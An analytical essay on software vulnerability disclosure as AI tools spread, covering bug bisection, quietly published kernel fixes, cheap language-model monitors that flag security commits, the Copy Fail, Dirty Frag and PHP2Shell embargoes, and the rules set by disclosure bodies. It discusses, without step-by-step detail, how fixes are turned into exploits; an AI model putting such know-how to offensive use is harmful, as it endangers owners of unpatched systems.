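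A public list of products that contain a flaw but lack its fix might put similar pressure on downstream vendors. But the study covered vendors releasing patches for their own products, and testing and release schedules can cause much of a downstream delay. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT, a US body that coordinates vulnerability reports, had not disclosed, so a list from an unknown research tool might have less effect than one from an official body.

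*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats this pressure as something a public body can use. In its model, a planner sets how long a vendor has to release a patch before the flaw becomes public, aiming to minimise the cost to society. The deadline affects how fast the vendor works and how good the patch is. Such a body could use bisection to identify which downstream vendors to press, but a deadline has little effect on a company that no longer supports the product or no longer exists.

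Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patched vulnerabilities attracted more attacks on average than secret ones or published ones without a patch. When a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. This supports the view that attackers learn of a flaw mainly from its fix, so a tool that later identifies the bug's origin adds less to what they know. The spike also means that the first days after a fix are especially dangerous.

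Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws whose details had a more limited release. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks and spread them to more of the potential targets, but it didn't increase the total number of attacks. The effect was larger when more vulnerabilities were being reported, and they suggest that attackers may choose these periods because defenders have too much to handle. If so, a tool that helps defenders sort through many fixes would be most useful at those times, as would a tool that helps attackers pick the fixes defenders haven't reached.

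### What happens when both sides have better tools

Both sides will probably use bisection, so another way to ask the question is what happens when attackers and defenders improve together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for zero-day vulnerabilities. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them, the defender's is enough to find D, and the two search independently. As long as neither A nor D is more than N, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is:

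A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. The number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and reaches zero when both find all ten. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who has then missed few flaws.

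Patched flaws fit this model only loosely, since the upstream developers have already found them. The model fits better if each downstream product that still lacks a particular fix counts as a separate gap. A company that checks a tenth of its branches leaves attackers plenty of gaps, and easier bisection could help it check nearly all its branches.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which should be common here because everyone starts from the same public fixes. That benefit depends on the defender repairing the product first. Their model assumes that a defender who finds a flaw also closes it, but both sides may know about a patched flaw for months while a phone maker tests the fix.

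*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar objection about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. If both sides invest, defenders may eventually benefit more. But if attackers automate and a small manufacturer does nothing, the attackers gain, even when good defensive tools are available.

### Whether defenders can keep up with repairs

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the main bottleneck is shifting from finding bugs to repairing them. They use "bugonomics" for the study of how a vulnerability's value changes with the cost of finding it, proving it matters and fixing it. Language models have made it much cheaper to find possible vulnerabilities, but people still have to check them, review the patches and release the repaired software.

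Pesoli and colleagues' clearest example is a search of Firefox's code with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, and 22 of them, about one in five, turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 if each took between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. These are assumed rates, not Mozilla's actual costs.

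Checking which versions are affected is part of this work, and Pesoli and colleagues expect bug reports that include this check to become more valuable to the organisations that pay for them. At their hourly rates, the half hour an expert needs for the check costs $50 to $125, compared with a median of about $3.30 for LLMBisect. However, LLMBisect starts from a fix, so it can't help with a new report until somebody has drafted a fix.

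Bisection saves relatively little time on a bug if the backport then takes days. It saves much more when it shows that a product doesn't need the backport. Suppose a team has 100 fixes to backport and handles them one at a time, at two days each. The average fix is ready after 101 days. If bisection shows that 40 of the fixes repair flaws the product never had, the team can skip them, and the average for the other 60 falls to 61 days at the same pace. The gain is smaller if the team already skips most irrelevant fixes.

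Attackers don't have this queue of repairs, but they have other constraints. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers use whichever method is cheapest and most reliable. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities, 22% with stolen or misused credentials and 16% with phishing. An attacker who can buy a password may not need a better list of vulnerable versions. This limits how much bisection can add to the total number of attacks, but it offers little protection to someone whose router has no password worth stealing and a flaw that anyone can reach.

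The argument about repair capacity seems right, but the evidence for it is thin. Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that their figures come from public reports, mostly by well-resourced organisations that have reason to publicise their successes but not their failures. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Bynario, a company whose work they cite as an early example of using language models for security.

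### A worked example

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how large the two effects might be. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance between attack and defence can refer to different things, such as how much damage attacks do or how hard they are to carry out. This example measures exposure in system-days, counting one for each day that a system is unpatched and attackers have a working exploit for it.

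Suppose 1,000 systems run a vulnerable product, and follow them for a year after the fix becomes public:

- 800 systems install the repair on day 19. This is the same as the median Firefox delay that Xiao and colleagues reported, but the product here is an imaginary downstream one.
- 200 systems never install it.
- Attackers have a working exploit after two days.
- A bisection tool lets the maintainers ship the repair three days sooner and the attackers start six hours sooner.

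Without the tool, the 800 systems are exposed for 17 days each and the other 200 for 363 days each, a total of 86,200 system-days. The tool saves maintainers three days, which removes 2,400 system-days, and saves attackers six hours, which adds 250. Total exposure falls by 2,150 system-days, or about 2.5%.

The percentage is small because the systems that never get the repair account for 84% of the original exposure, and the tool does nothing for them. If u is the share of such systems, d the days the maintainers save and h the days the attackers save, the average change in exposure per system is:

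h − (1 − u) × d

The tool does more harm than good when u is greater than 1 − h/d. With the numbers above, this happens only if more than about 92% of systems never get the repair. If the maintainers save one day instead of three, the threshold falls to 75%. If they save no time, perhaps because the repair has to wait for a scheduled release, the tool increases exposure however many systems get the repair.

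Counting every day equally somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because attacks tend to spike just after a patch. Attackers gain six hours near the start, while maintainers eliminate exposure on days 16 to 19. But each early hour would have to be almost ten times as harmful as each later one to cancel the benefit.

How quickly attackers can write an exploit matters more. If they needed 30 days, the 800 systems would be repaired before the exploit existed, and repairing them three days sooner would prevent nothing. The tool would then add 50 system-days of exposure, all on the systems that never get the repair. So as models speed up exploit writing, bisection becomes more useful to defenders.

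#### If the tool reveals new targets

So far the example assumes that attackers would have found all the vulnerable systems anyway. Suppose instead that some of the 200 systems that never get the repair run a version no advisory lists, and that attackers would overlook them all year without the tool. With the tool, each of these systems is exposed for about 363 extra days, and just six of them are enough to cancel the whole benefit to the other 800.

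| Maintainers save | Attackers save | Share of never-patched systems that the tool reveals | The tool does net harm if the never-patched share is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 hours | None | 92% |
| 1 day | 6 hours | None | 75% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | None | 50% |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1% | 41% |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 5% | 13% |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 7% |

The answer therefore depends much more on whether bisection leads attackers to systems they would otherwise have missed than on the hours it saves them. Nobody seems to have measured how often it does, and this probably varies a lot between products. Few copies of a self-updating browser stay unpatched for long, so bisection would almost certainly help defenders more there. But many home routers never get updates, so the harm from a small number of newly revealed targets could outweigh the benefit.

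The example also leaves out owners who use the new information to replace or disconnect their devices. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security*, describe the same conflict for software companies: an update protects only the customers who install it, while disclosing the flaw helps attackers work out how to exploit it. In the example, persuading seven of the 200 owners to disconnect their devices when the exploit appeared would prevent more exposure than shipping the repair three days sooner to the other 800.

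## Can a security fix be kept quiet when the code is public?

Maintainers can keep a security fix quiet, but they can't count on it staying quiet for long. They publish the repair without mentioning what an attacker could do with the flaw, and hope that users install it before anyone works that out. Language models make this riskier because using one to check every new commit costs little. Even when the silence works, the people who ship the software don't learn that the fix is urgent.

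### Why maintainers fix flaws quietly

According to *Silent Taint-Style Vulnerability Fixes Identification* (2024), many open-source organisations follow a form of coordinated disclosure that recommends fixing a flaw silently and disclosing it later. In the Linux kernel, a silent fix is mixed in with a few hundred other commits a day.

Attackers can act within hours of an announcement, as two examples in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) show. They first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a Python notebook, nine hours after its advisory came out, although nobody had published a proof of concept. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

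Linux developers would rather fix every bug quickly than single some out, because someone may be able to turn any kernel misbehavior into an attack. Kaufman (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, calls this attitude "bugs are bugs". Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, in *Dirty Frag*, an analysis from the security company Reconix, point out that the kernel has a private list for reporting flaws, but every fix has to go through public review before it can enter the code.

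### What the silence costs downstream

A downstream team that chooses which patches to apply has no reason to rush one that looks routine. It may wait for an advisory. Advisories came out a median of 25 days after the patch in earlier research cited by Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*.

A fix can be public for more than a year before the flaw gets a CVE record. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-2024-11680, a flaw that let attackers take remote control of servers. Developers committed the fix in May 2023, but the CVE record didn't appear until November 2024. By then, attackers had been exploiting the flaw widely, and most affected systems were still vulnerable. Han and colleagues blame the silent release, though some system owners would probably have been slow to patch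 anyway.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a clearer case. This kernel flaw let an ordinary user take full control of a machine on most Linux distributions. The security company Theori found it with an AI tool and reported it to the kernel's developers, who committed the fix to the main kernel on 1 April 2026. About three weeks later the kernel team issued a CVE record for it, one of the great many it issues. On 29 April Theori published the details and a working exploit.

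Theori hadn't warned the distributions privately, so most of their security teams learned how serious the flaw was at the same time as everyone else. Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon Linux and SUSE had no updates ready. Recent versions of Fedora already had the fix, probably because Fedora regularly moves to new kernels and so gets urgent fixes without having to identify them.

Debian uses an older kernel, and the upstream release that fixed that kernel came out on 30 April. Debian issued its own update less than nine hours later. Nobody had treated the backport as urgent for four weeks, but writing it then took about a day.

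The kernel's developers did not deliberately keep the Copy Fail fix quiet. They maintained that nothing had distinguished the bug from the others they fix every week until someone built a website and an exploit for it. If that's right, they couldn't have labelled the fix as critical in April, and only Theori could have warned the distributions.

### A fix that stayed quiet for a week

Copy Fail led the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws, and he found two in the kernel's networking code. These flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, also let an ordinary user take over most Linux systems. Kim followed the usual procedure for that part of the kernel, explaining the danger on the private security list and posting the fixes on a public one without mentioning the risk.

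| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the first flaw privately and posts a patch publicly |
| 30 April | He does the same for the second flaw. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen reports that flaw too |
| 4 May | Chen posts a different repair for the second flaw, which developers later adopt |
| 5 May | A maintainer commits Chen's repair to the public networking branch |
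| 7 May | Kim warns the distributions privately, under a five-day embargo. An outsider publishes an exploit, and Kim then publishes everything |
| 8 May | The repair for the second flaw reaches the main kernel |

Most of these dates come from Laovakul and Pawanawiwat. They date the networking commit to 7 May, but Kim himself dated it to 5 May in a message that Schaumann (2026) quotes in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*.

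Some people suspected a leak, so the outsider, who uses the name SiCk, explained on a public security mailing list what had happened (SiCk, 2026, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*). Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, had publicly remarked that the new commit was in the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the commit, recognised the flaw and wrote an exploit, without any contact with the people under the embargo. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, welcomed the correction and added that the episode "tells us a lot about how folks are quickly going from fixes -> exploits" (James, 2026, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*).

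SiCk's account doesn't mention AI, so the case shows only that a knowledgeable person can identify the vulnerability behind a quiet fix. This one was also unusually easy to recognise, because Copy Fail had made experts alert to that kind of bug and the public patches named the affected functions and described the missing safeguard. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat think that anyone who follows kernel security could have narrowed down the flaw within hours. They think the embargo protected only Kim's exploit code, because anyone reading the list could already work out the flaw.

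The distributions were the worst affected. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat report that AlmaLinux released patched kernels the same day, while Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Debian were still preparing theirs. One of the two flaws had no accepted fix. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security alerts, the flaws didn't have CVE numbers at that point. In a Hacker News discussion started by john_strinlai, one commenter argued that SiCk didn't break the embargo, because publishing the fix had already broken it.

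The hurry also caused a new problem. Kim later reported that the 5 May repair had accidentally made another flaw exploitable, which stayed open for about nine days. A bisection tool that traced this newer flaw would end at that repair, which was itself a security fix.

### Probes ten minutes after a fix

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy was fixing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers and clients in the programming language OCaml. Such a flaw lets visitors request files outside the folder a website is meant to share. Someone had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported it privately. Madhavapeddy posted the fix publicly, without drawing attention to it, so that other developers could review it. He would normally have allowed a few days for review and a week or two for the release.

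About ten minutes later, his own website was receiving requests that matched the bug. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code for fixes, and released the repaired version soon after.

This is one maintainer's observation, and coincidence could explain it. Automated scanners routinely try path traversal, an old and common flaw, on all sorts of websites, and Madhavapeddy doesn't report how often his site received such requests before he opened the fix. But he says the requests had the exact pattern of the bug, and a cohttp maintainer's website is an obvious place to try it. The software that Google's researchers found in November, which turned security updates for web applications into exploits, shows that such watchers exist, but not that one of them was behind these requests.

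In his other, more informative experiment, he asked AI agents, before studying the patch, to look for problems in how the library handled file paths. One model refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute. He argues that even a rumour of a bug is now enough for an attacker to find it, so hiding the details no longer delays attacks. But he knew which library to search and what kind of flaw to look for, which is more than an attacker would learn from most rumours, and the flaw seems to have been simple.

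### How well software can spot an unlabelled fix

Most fixes attract no expert attention, so anyone hunting for them has to sort through all the other commits. Kaufman ran a small test of whether language models could do this sorting, using the Dirty Frag commit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all identified it as a security fix when given the whole commit. When he gave them only the code changes, Gemini rated it as certainly a security fix, ChatGPT as probably one, and Claude as probably not one. He ran each test once and warned readers not to make much of the differences.

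Larger studies also suggest that the commit message reveals more than the code does. Loose and colleagues trained 270 models using 20 datasets with more than 180,000 commits in total. CodeBERT, a small model, had an F1 of 0.76 on projects it hadn't seen in training when given the whole commit, 0.77 when given only the message, and 0.53 when given only the code.

Models given only code did especially poorly when false alarms had to be rare. When set to flag at most 0.5% of ordinary commits, they all missed at least 80% of the security fixes. The code changes often contained no decisive sign of a security fix. A missing check, for example, may matter only because of how a distant part of the program uses the result.

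These figures probably understate what the best models of 2026 can do. The largest model that Loose and colleagues trained had 80 billion parameters, and none of the 270 could explore the rest of the codebase as an agent can. The researchers tried stronger models but couldn't test them fairly. Claude Opus 4.7, when shown only code changes, repeatedly gave the correct CVE number or commit identifier, presumably from memory.

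Other studies report better results, partly because their tests were easier. In *VFCionX*, Cui, Wu and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.81 on commits from five C and C++ projects. Their tool reads the commit message, the code and any linked discussion, some of which may date from after the flaw became public. It was also trained on the same five projects, and Loose and colleagues found that testing on projects outside the training data lowers scores considerably.

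Han and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4o. When it flagged a commit as a security fix, it was right 86% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 14.4% of ordinary commits. Another of their methods did better overall, but it received the CVE number whenever a commit had one. That number largely reveals that the commit is a security fix, and a silent fix doesn't have one yet.

Because security fixes are rare, a false-alarm rate of 14.4% would make most of the agent's alarms false. Suppose 100 of a project's 10,000 commits are security fixes. The agent would wrongly flag about 1,430 of the other commits, so even if it caught all 100 fixes, fewer than 7% of its alarms would be real. A code-only model held to a 0.5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms and catch at most 20 fixes.

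That second result doesn't help a distribution that wants every fix, but it might help an attacker, who needs only a few. Pu and colleagues' agent cost about $4 per attempt at a Linux proof of concept, so one attempt for each of the 70 alarms would cost around $280.

#### A monitor that costs $5 a week

The most practical evidence comes from a hobby project described in *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* (Lim, 2026). The program watches ten open-source projects and uses language models to judge whether each new commit fixes a vulnerability. A small model screens the commits, and a larger one examines the likely fixes.

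The program flagged 152 commits in about three months. Of these, 47 matched published CVE records, a separate AI agent judged another 64 to be real, and 41 were false alarms. The program found 35 of the 47 before their CVE records came out, by two days on average and nearly 27 days at most. Lim cut the cost from about $10 a week to about $5.

Nobody has checked how many fixes the monitor missed, and 64 of its successes were confirmed only by another model. Still, it gave useful warnings for very little money. Like Loose and colleagues, Lim found that commit messages "do half the work" of identifying a fix. Some mentioned a CVE number, and most false alarms came from commits whose messages gave no useful context.

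Many fixes aren't well hidden. The 2025 BSidesSF conference talk *using ai to discover silently patch vulnerabilities in open source* describes using two language models to read projects' public changelogs, with security engineers checking the results. This uncovered more than 600 vulnerabilities, a quarter of them of high or critical severity. Most had never been reported. Defenders could have found them by reading the changelogs, but few have time to do that for every program they use.

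### Kaufman's argument that AI strains both approaches

Kaufman wrote his post the day after the Dirty Frag embargo collapsed. He argues that AI is undermining both quiet fixes and long embargoes. Quiet fixes used to work fairly well because examining commits was tedious and rarely turned up anything useful. Now AI is finding so many flaws that a larger share of commits are security fixes, so examining commits is more likely to reveal one, and models can do the reading.

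Long embargoes depend on nobody else finding the flaw. When discovery was slow, a researcher who gave a vendor 90 days could expect to remain the only one who knew. That's much less likely now that many groups are using AI to search the same software. Kaufman gives the example of Chen, who reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim did. An embargo can then do harm by making the problem seem less urgent than it is and limiting who can work on the repair. Kaufman tentatively favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, and thinks AI could help defenders work fast enough for such short embargoes to be useful.

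The nine hours are weak evidence about embargoes in general, because Copy Fail had just shown people where to look and Kim's patch was already public when Chen's report arrived. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat nevertheless describe the report as independent. Without such clues, two people are much less likely to find the same obscure bug in the same week.

The argument about quiet fixes is stronger, because Lim's monitor already does cheaply what Kaufman describes. But AI may have hastened this problem more than it caused it. Hacker News commenter tptacek replied that "you can't patch software without disclosing vulnerabilities", and that this has been true since tools for comparing compiled programs appeared. On this view, quiet fixes worked only because few people had the skill to identify the vulnerabilities from the patches.

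Some maintainers would go further than Kaufman. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. Coopersmith (2026), in a reply with the same title, wrote that the Linux kernel's maintainers seemed to agree, as did those of several widely used DNS servers, which translate internet names into addresses.

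Dropping embargoes would end false secrecy, but distributions would still need time to prepare. In the Dirty Frag case, the patches were public for a week before anyone warned the distributions. A warning on 30 April would have given them that week to test and build repaired kernels, even if the secret had still leaked when it did. So the case supports earlier warnings to distributions at least as much as it supports shorter embargoes.

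### How much a commit message should reveal

An informative commit message helps defenders and attackers alike. Bisection tools benefit too, and LLMBisect's accuracy fell from 91% to 71% without messages.

Developers can try to describe what is wrong with the code without saying what an attacker could do with it. A bisection tool mainly needs the description of the flaw, so the omission should barely affect it. Kim did roughly this, and so do many Linux developers. Downstream teams no longer see that the fix is urgent, but somebody can tell them through a private warning or a later CVE record.

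An expert can often infer the danger from a plain technical description, as SiCk did, and so can a model. Cui and colleagues note that developers unevenly follow the coordinated-disclosure advice to leave vulnerability details out of commit messages. One Linux commit message they cite describes a possible crash from a null pointer, which many readers would recognise as a potential security problem.

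Leaving a commit message nearly empty probably does more harm than good. Attackers can still read the code, but defenders who need to trace and backport the fix permanently lose their best guide, because developers normally can't reword a published commit. Kondo and colleagues found that newer agents can trace Java bugs fairly well without commit messages, so the loss to defenders may shrink. But models that can do this will presumably also get better at recognising a security fix from the code alone.

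Maintainers could also give a false reason for the change. Nyffenegger (2026), who runs the security training company PentesterLab, argues that this might still hide a fix, although padding it with irrelevant changes no longer does. He doubts that open-source projects can lie this way without giving up the transparency that makes them open source. The false reason would also mislead defenders, since a distribution's maintainers who read "improve performance" may decide not to backport the change, and a bisection tool would search the history for the wrong thing.

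### Public code that nobody has noticed

A security fix can be public without anyone noticing its importance. People who build tools to analyse patches sometimes overlook this when they argue that the tools reveal nothing new because attackers can already read the code. The Copy Fail fix was public for four weeks, and the distributions didn't recognise its importance, although they had strong reasons to look for such fixes. SiCk wrote the Dirty Frag exploit after Spengler had publicly pointed to the commit. Spengler revealed no secret information, but he showed people which of that day's several hundred commits to read.

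People who know a flaw exists can't always find its fix quickly. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that start from a CVE description and look for the commit that repaired the flaw. For the Linux kernel, the tools had to search an average of 1,832 candidate commits per vulnerability. Across all the projects tested, the best trained model ranked the right commit first about 23% of the time. A tool that searched the web for links did so 53% of the time, but it depends on someone having already published the link between the flaw and the commit.

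The argument that another tool for flagging security fixes gives attackers little new information is becoming more accurate as models improve. If a hobbyist can watch ten projects for $5 a week, capable attackers can presumably watch the popular ones. The argument is weaker for small projects and old commits, because fewer people are likely to have examined them.

For bug bisection, it therefore matters how the analyst found the fix. Unlike tracing a well-known CVE, searching years of commits for unlabelled fixes and publishing the results tells people about flaws that many of them had not noticed.

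## What do disclosure rules ask once a fix exists?

Disclosure rules mostly cover new flaws. Once a fix is public, they mainly set how long the researcher should withhold the technical details, though some set no period at all. Hardly any include guidance for someone who studies an old fix and finds a product that never received it.

### Deadlines before and after a fix

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that passes vulnerability reports on to the companies concerned, publishes vulnerabilities after a fixed period even if there is no patch. Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, gives companies longer and, once they release a patch, waits again before publishing. Linux distributions use a private mailing list, linux-distros, to prepare updates before a flaw becomes public, and the Linux kernel's security team has separate rules. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated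 disclosure policy* (2025) is one of the policies AI companies have written for flaws their models find in other people's software.

| Rules | Longest normal wait before publication | Details after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the report | No extra wait |
| Project Zero | 90 days from the report, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | 30 days after the patch, if it came in time |
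| linux-distros | 14 days from the first message to the list | Researchers must publish any exploit they gave the list within 7 days of the announcement |
| Linux kernel security team | 7 days once a fix is ready, or 14 in exceptional cases | The team publishes none without the reporter's permission |
| OpenAI | No deadline | Usually only with the developers' consent |
| Anthropic, for flaws found by Mythos Preview | 135 days from the report (90 plus 45) | Included in the 135 days |

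ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, describes how companies should receive reports and publish advisories, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. Advisories should let customers work out whether they have an affected version and what to do about it. This guidance covers the period after a fix fairly well, but only for companies that know which of their products need the fix.

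Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install a patch before anyone publishes instructions for an attack. Dan Kaminsky sought a similar delay in 2008, after he found a serious flaw in DNS, the internet's naming system. Many vendors prepared patches together. The patches were hard to interpret, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until people had installed them. Moussouris, who helped Kaminsky gather the people he needed, recalls in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that a security company accidentally published a blog post about the flaw 13 days after the patches came out.

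A wait like this protects users less when a model can write an attack from the patch, but it still keeps a finished exploit away from attackers who can't or won't write one themselves.

#### Clocks that start at different times

The embargo period on the linux-distros mailing list starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists, while the kernel team's seven-day period starts only when a robust fix is ready. The Linux kernel documentation allows those seven days only for testing and large coordinated rollouts. Because the two periods start at different points, the documentation strongly recommends that researchers not contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

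That advice can leave the distributions with very little warning. In the Dirty Frag case, a researcher who followed it could not have warned them until six days after the first patch was public.

#### What the rules say about a bug's origin

Under the kernel's rules, the security team won't process a bug report that lacks the affected version range. If someone found the bug with AI and proposes a fix, the fix must include a "Fixes:" line, which names the commit that introduced the bug. That line becomes public with the fix, so the kernel's developers evidently don't think a bug's origin needs to be kept secret. OpenAI's reports also typically give the affected versions or range of commits, though the company sends them privately.

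#### Open-ended deadlines and early notices

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company sets no deadlines because it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take developers longer to repair. OpenAI can still go public without the developers' consent, for example if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, or if the developers don't respond or seem unlikely to act. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy. Having no deadline helps developers who need more time, but downstream teams have no date to plan around.

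Project Zero has tried to shorten delays downstream. In a trial that began in July 2025, it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the company or project that received the report, the affected product, and the date the 90 days end, but gives no technical details. A phone maker that uses Arm's graphics driver, for instance, would learn that a fix was probably on its way and could schedule the testing, which took months in the Mali case. The trial relies on the assumption that such a notice tells attackers too little to help them find the flaw, which is less plausible now than it was in 2025.

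### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) turns some of these expectations into law. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

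The Act's reporting duties depend on an actual attack. It defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A router maker that knows its product lacks a two-year-old fix, but knows of no attack, does not have to report the vulnerability.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to repair known flaws without delay during a product's support period, and publish information about a flaw once an update is available. If they find a flaw in a third-party component, including an open-source one, they will have to tell its maintainer. Volunteers who don't sell their software largely fall outside the Act.

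All these duties fall on manufacturers. The Act doesn't require a researcher who discovers that a router still contains an old flaw to report it to anyone, even though the manufacturer can't act on the flaw until it knows about it.

### An old flaw in a product that no advisory lists

To illustrate this gap with the invented message library, suppose the maker of the hospital scanners did copy the March 2023 feature into its own version 2.8. The CVE record lists versions 3.0 to 5.3, so the maker believes its scanners are safe. A year after the fix, a researcher runs a bisection tool and finds the bug-inducing commit in the scanners' software. The flaw has been public for a year, but nobody else knows that the scanners have it.

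CERT/CC's rules fit this case fairly well, because its notes list which vendors' products have a flaw. CERT/CC would pass the report to the scanner maker and normally publish after 45 days. Testing and certifying an update for a hospital device may take longer, but CERT/CC can move the date in special circumstances. If OpenAI's researchers had found the problem, they would report it privately under the company's policy, with no deadline. They could go public if the maker never replied.

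Under Project Zero's rules, the disclosure date depends on whether the scanner counts as a new report. If it does, its maker has 90 days to produce a patch and users have another 30 days to install it. If the period for withholding details instead began with the library's fix in June 2025, it ended in July 2025 and the researcher could name the scanners today. Anthropic's 135-day period is ambiguous in the same way because it starts with a report to "the affected party", and the library's maintainers and the scanner maker would receive their reports a year apart.

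The linux-distros list is no help at all. It handles flaws that aren't public yet, and its members distribute operating systems.

Suppose instead that the flaw had been in the Linux kernel and the scanners ran an old copy of it. Under the kernel's guidance, reporters should check that a bug still exists in a recent version, because a significant share of reports concern bugs already fixed. The researcher's finding would fail that check. If a supported stable branch also lacked the fix, the researcher could ask for a backport to that branch, but the scanner maker would still have to take the fix from it.

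Under ISO/IEC 29147, the scanner maker should confirm the problem and publish an advisory, but the researcher doesn't have to report it to the maker. The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't apply even to the maker, because the EU regulates medical devices separately. It would apply to the maker of a router with the same flaw, but that maker would have to report the flaw only after an attack.

Under a sensible reading of these rules, the scanner's exposure is a new vulnerability, even though the library's flaw is old. The researcher would then tell the scanner's maker privately and wait before naming the product in public. Waiting doesn't harm the library's other users, because they already have access to the fix and the CVE record. The wait could reasonably be shorter than for a new flaw, since the maker can start from an existing fix.

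That works for one product, but a tool that checks thousands of old fixes against hundreds of products could produce more findings than anyone can report this way. OpenAI requires a security engineer to review every report that an automated system produces, which sensibly protects maintainers but limits how many reports OpenAI can send. Some manufacturers will also have closed down, and none of these rules works well when nobody is left to repair the product.

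### The PHP embargo of October 2026

An embargo on two flaws in PHP tested many of these rules. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

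According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody had a concrete way to attack it, and every proposed fix risked breaking existing software, opening new ways to crash servers, or forcing changes on many outside extensions. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure". A disclosure deadline might have forced a decision, but there was no outside reporter to set one.

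In July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack based on the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 16 October | A researcher tells the software supplier Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
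| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start circulating online. PHP brings its release forward by a day, and Calif mistakenly posts a video of its attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

The 71 days from the first report to the release would have met Project Zero's deadline but not CERT/CC's. In that time, PHP's developers had to repair every place in the code where the same mistake occurred. In an interview reported in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explained that the project publishes only source code. Most people get PHP from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or a ready-made package, and each supplier needed time to prepare its own version. The team also helped coordinate backports for versions that PHP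 no longer supports, and worked with companies such as Cloudflare that could block attacks on unpatched websites.

#### How the secret got out

Close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. Moussouris points out that every extra finder also becomes a party to the secret and makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 parties had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be:

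1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The first public leak was a post on Hacker News, which appeared before anyone could install a fix. It included the CVE numbers, the type of flaw, and a claim that the flaw affected versions going back to PHP 5. The user who posted it later said they hadn't known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

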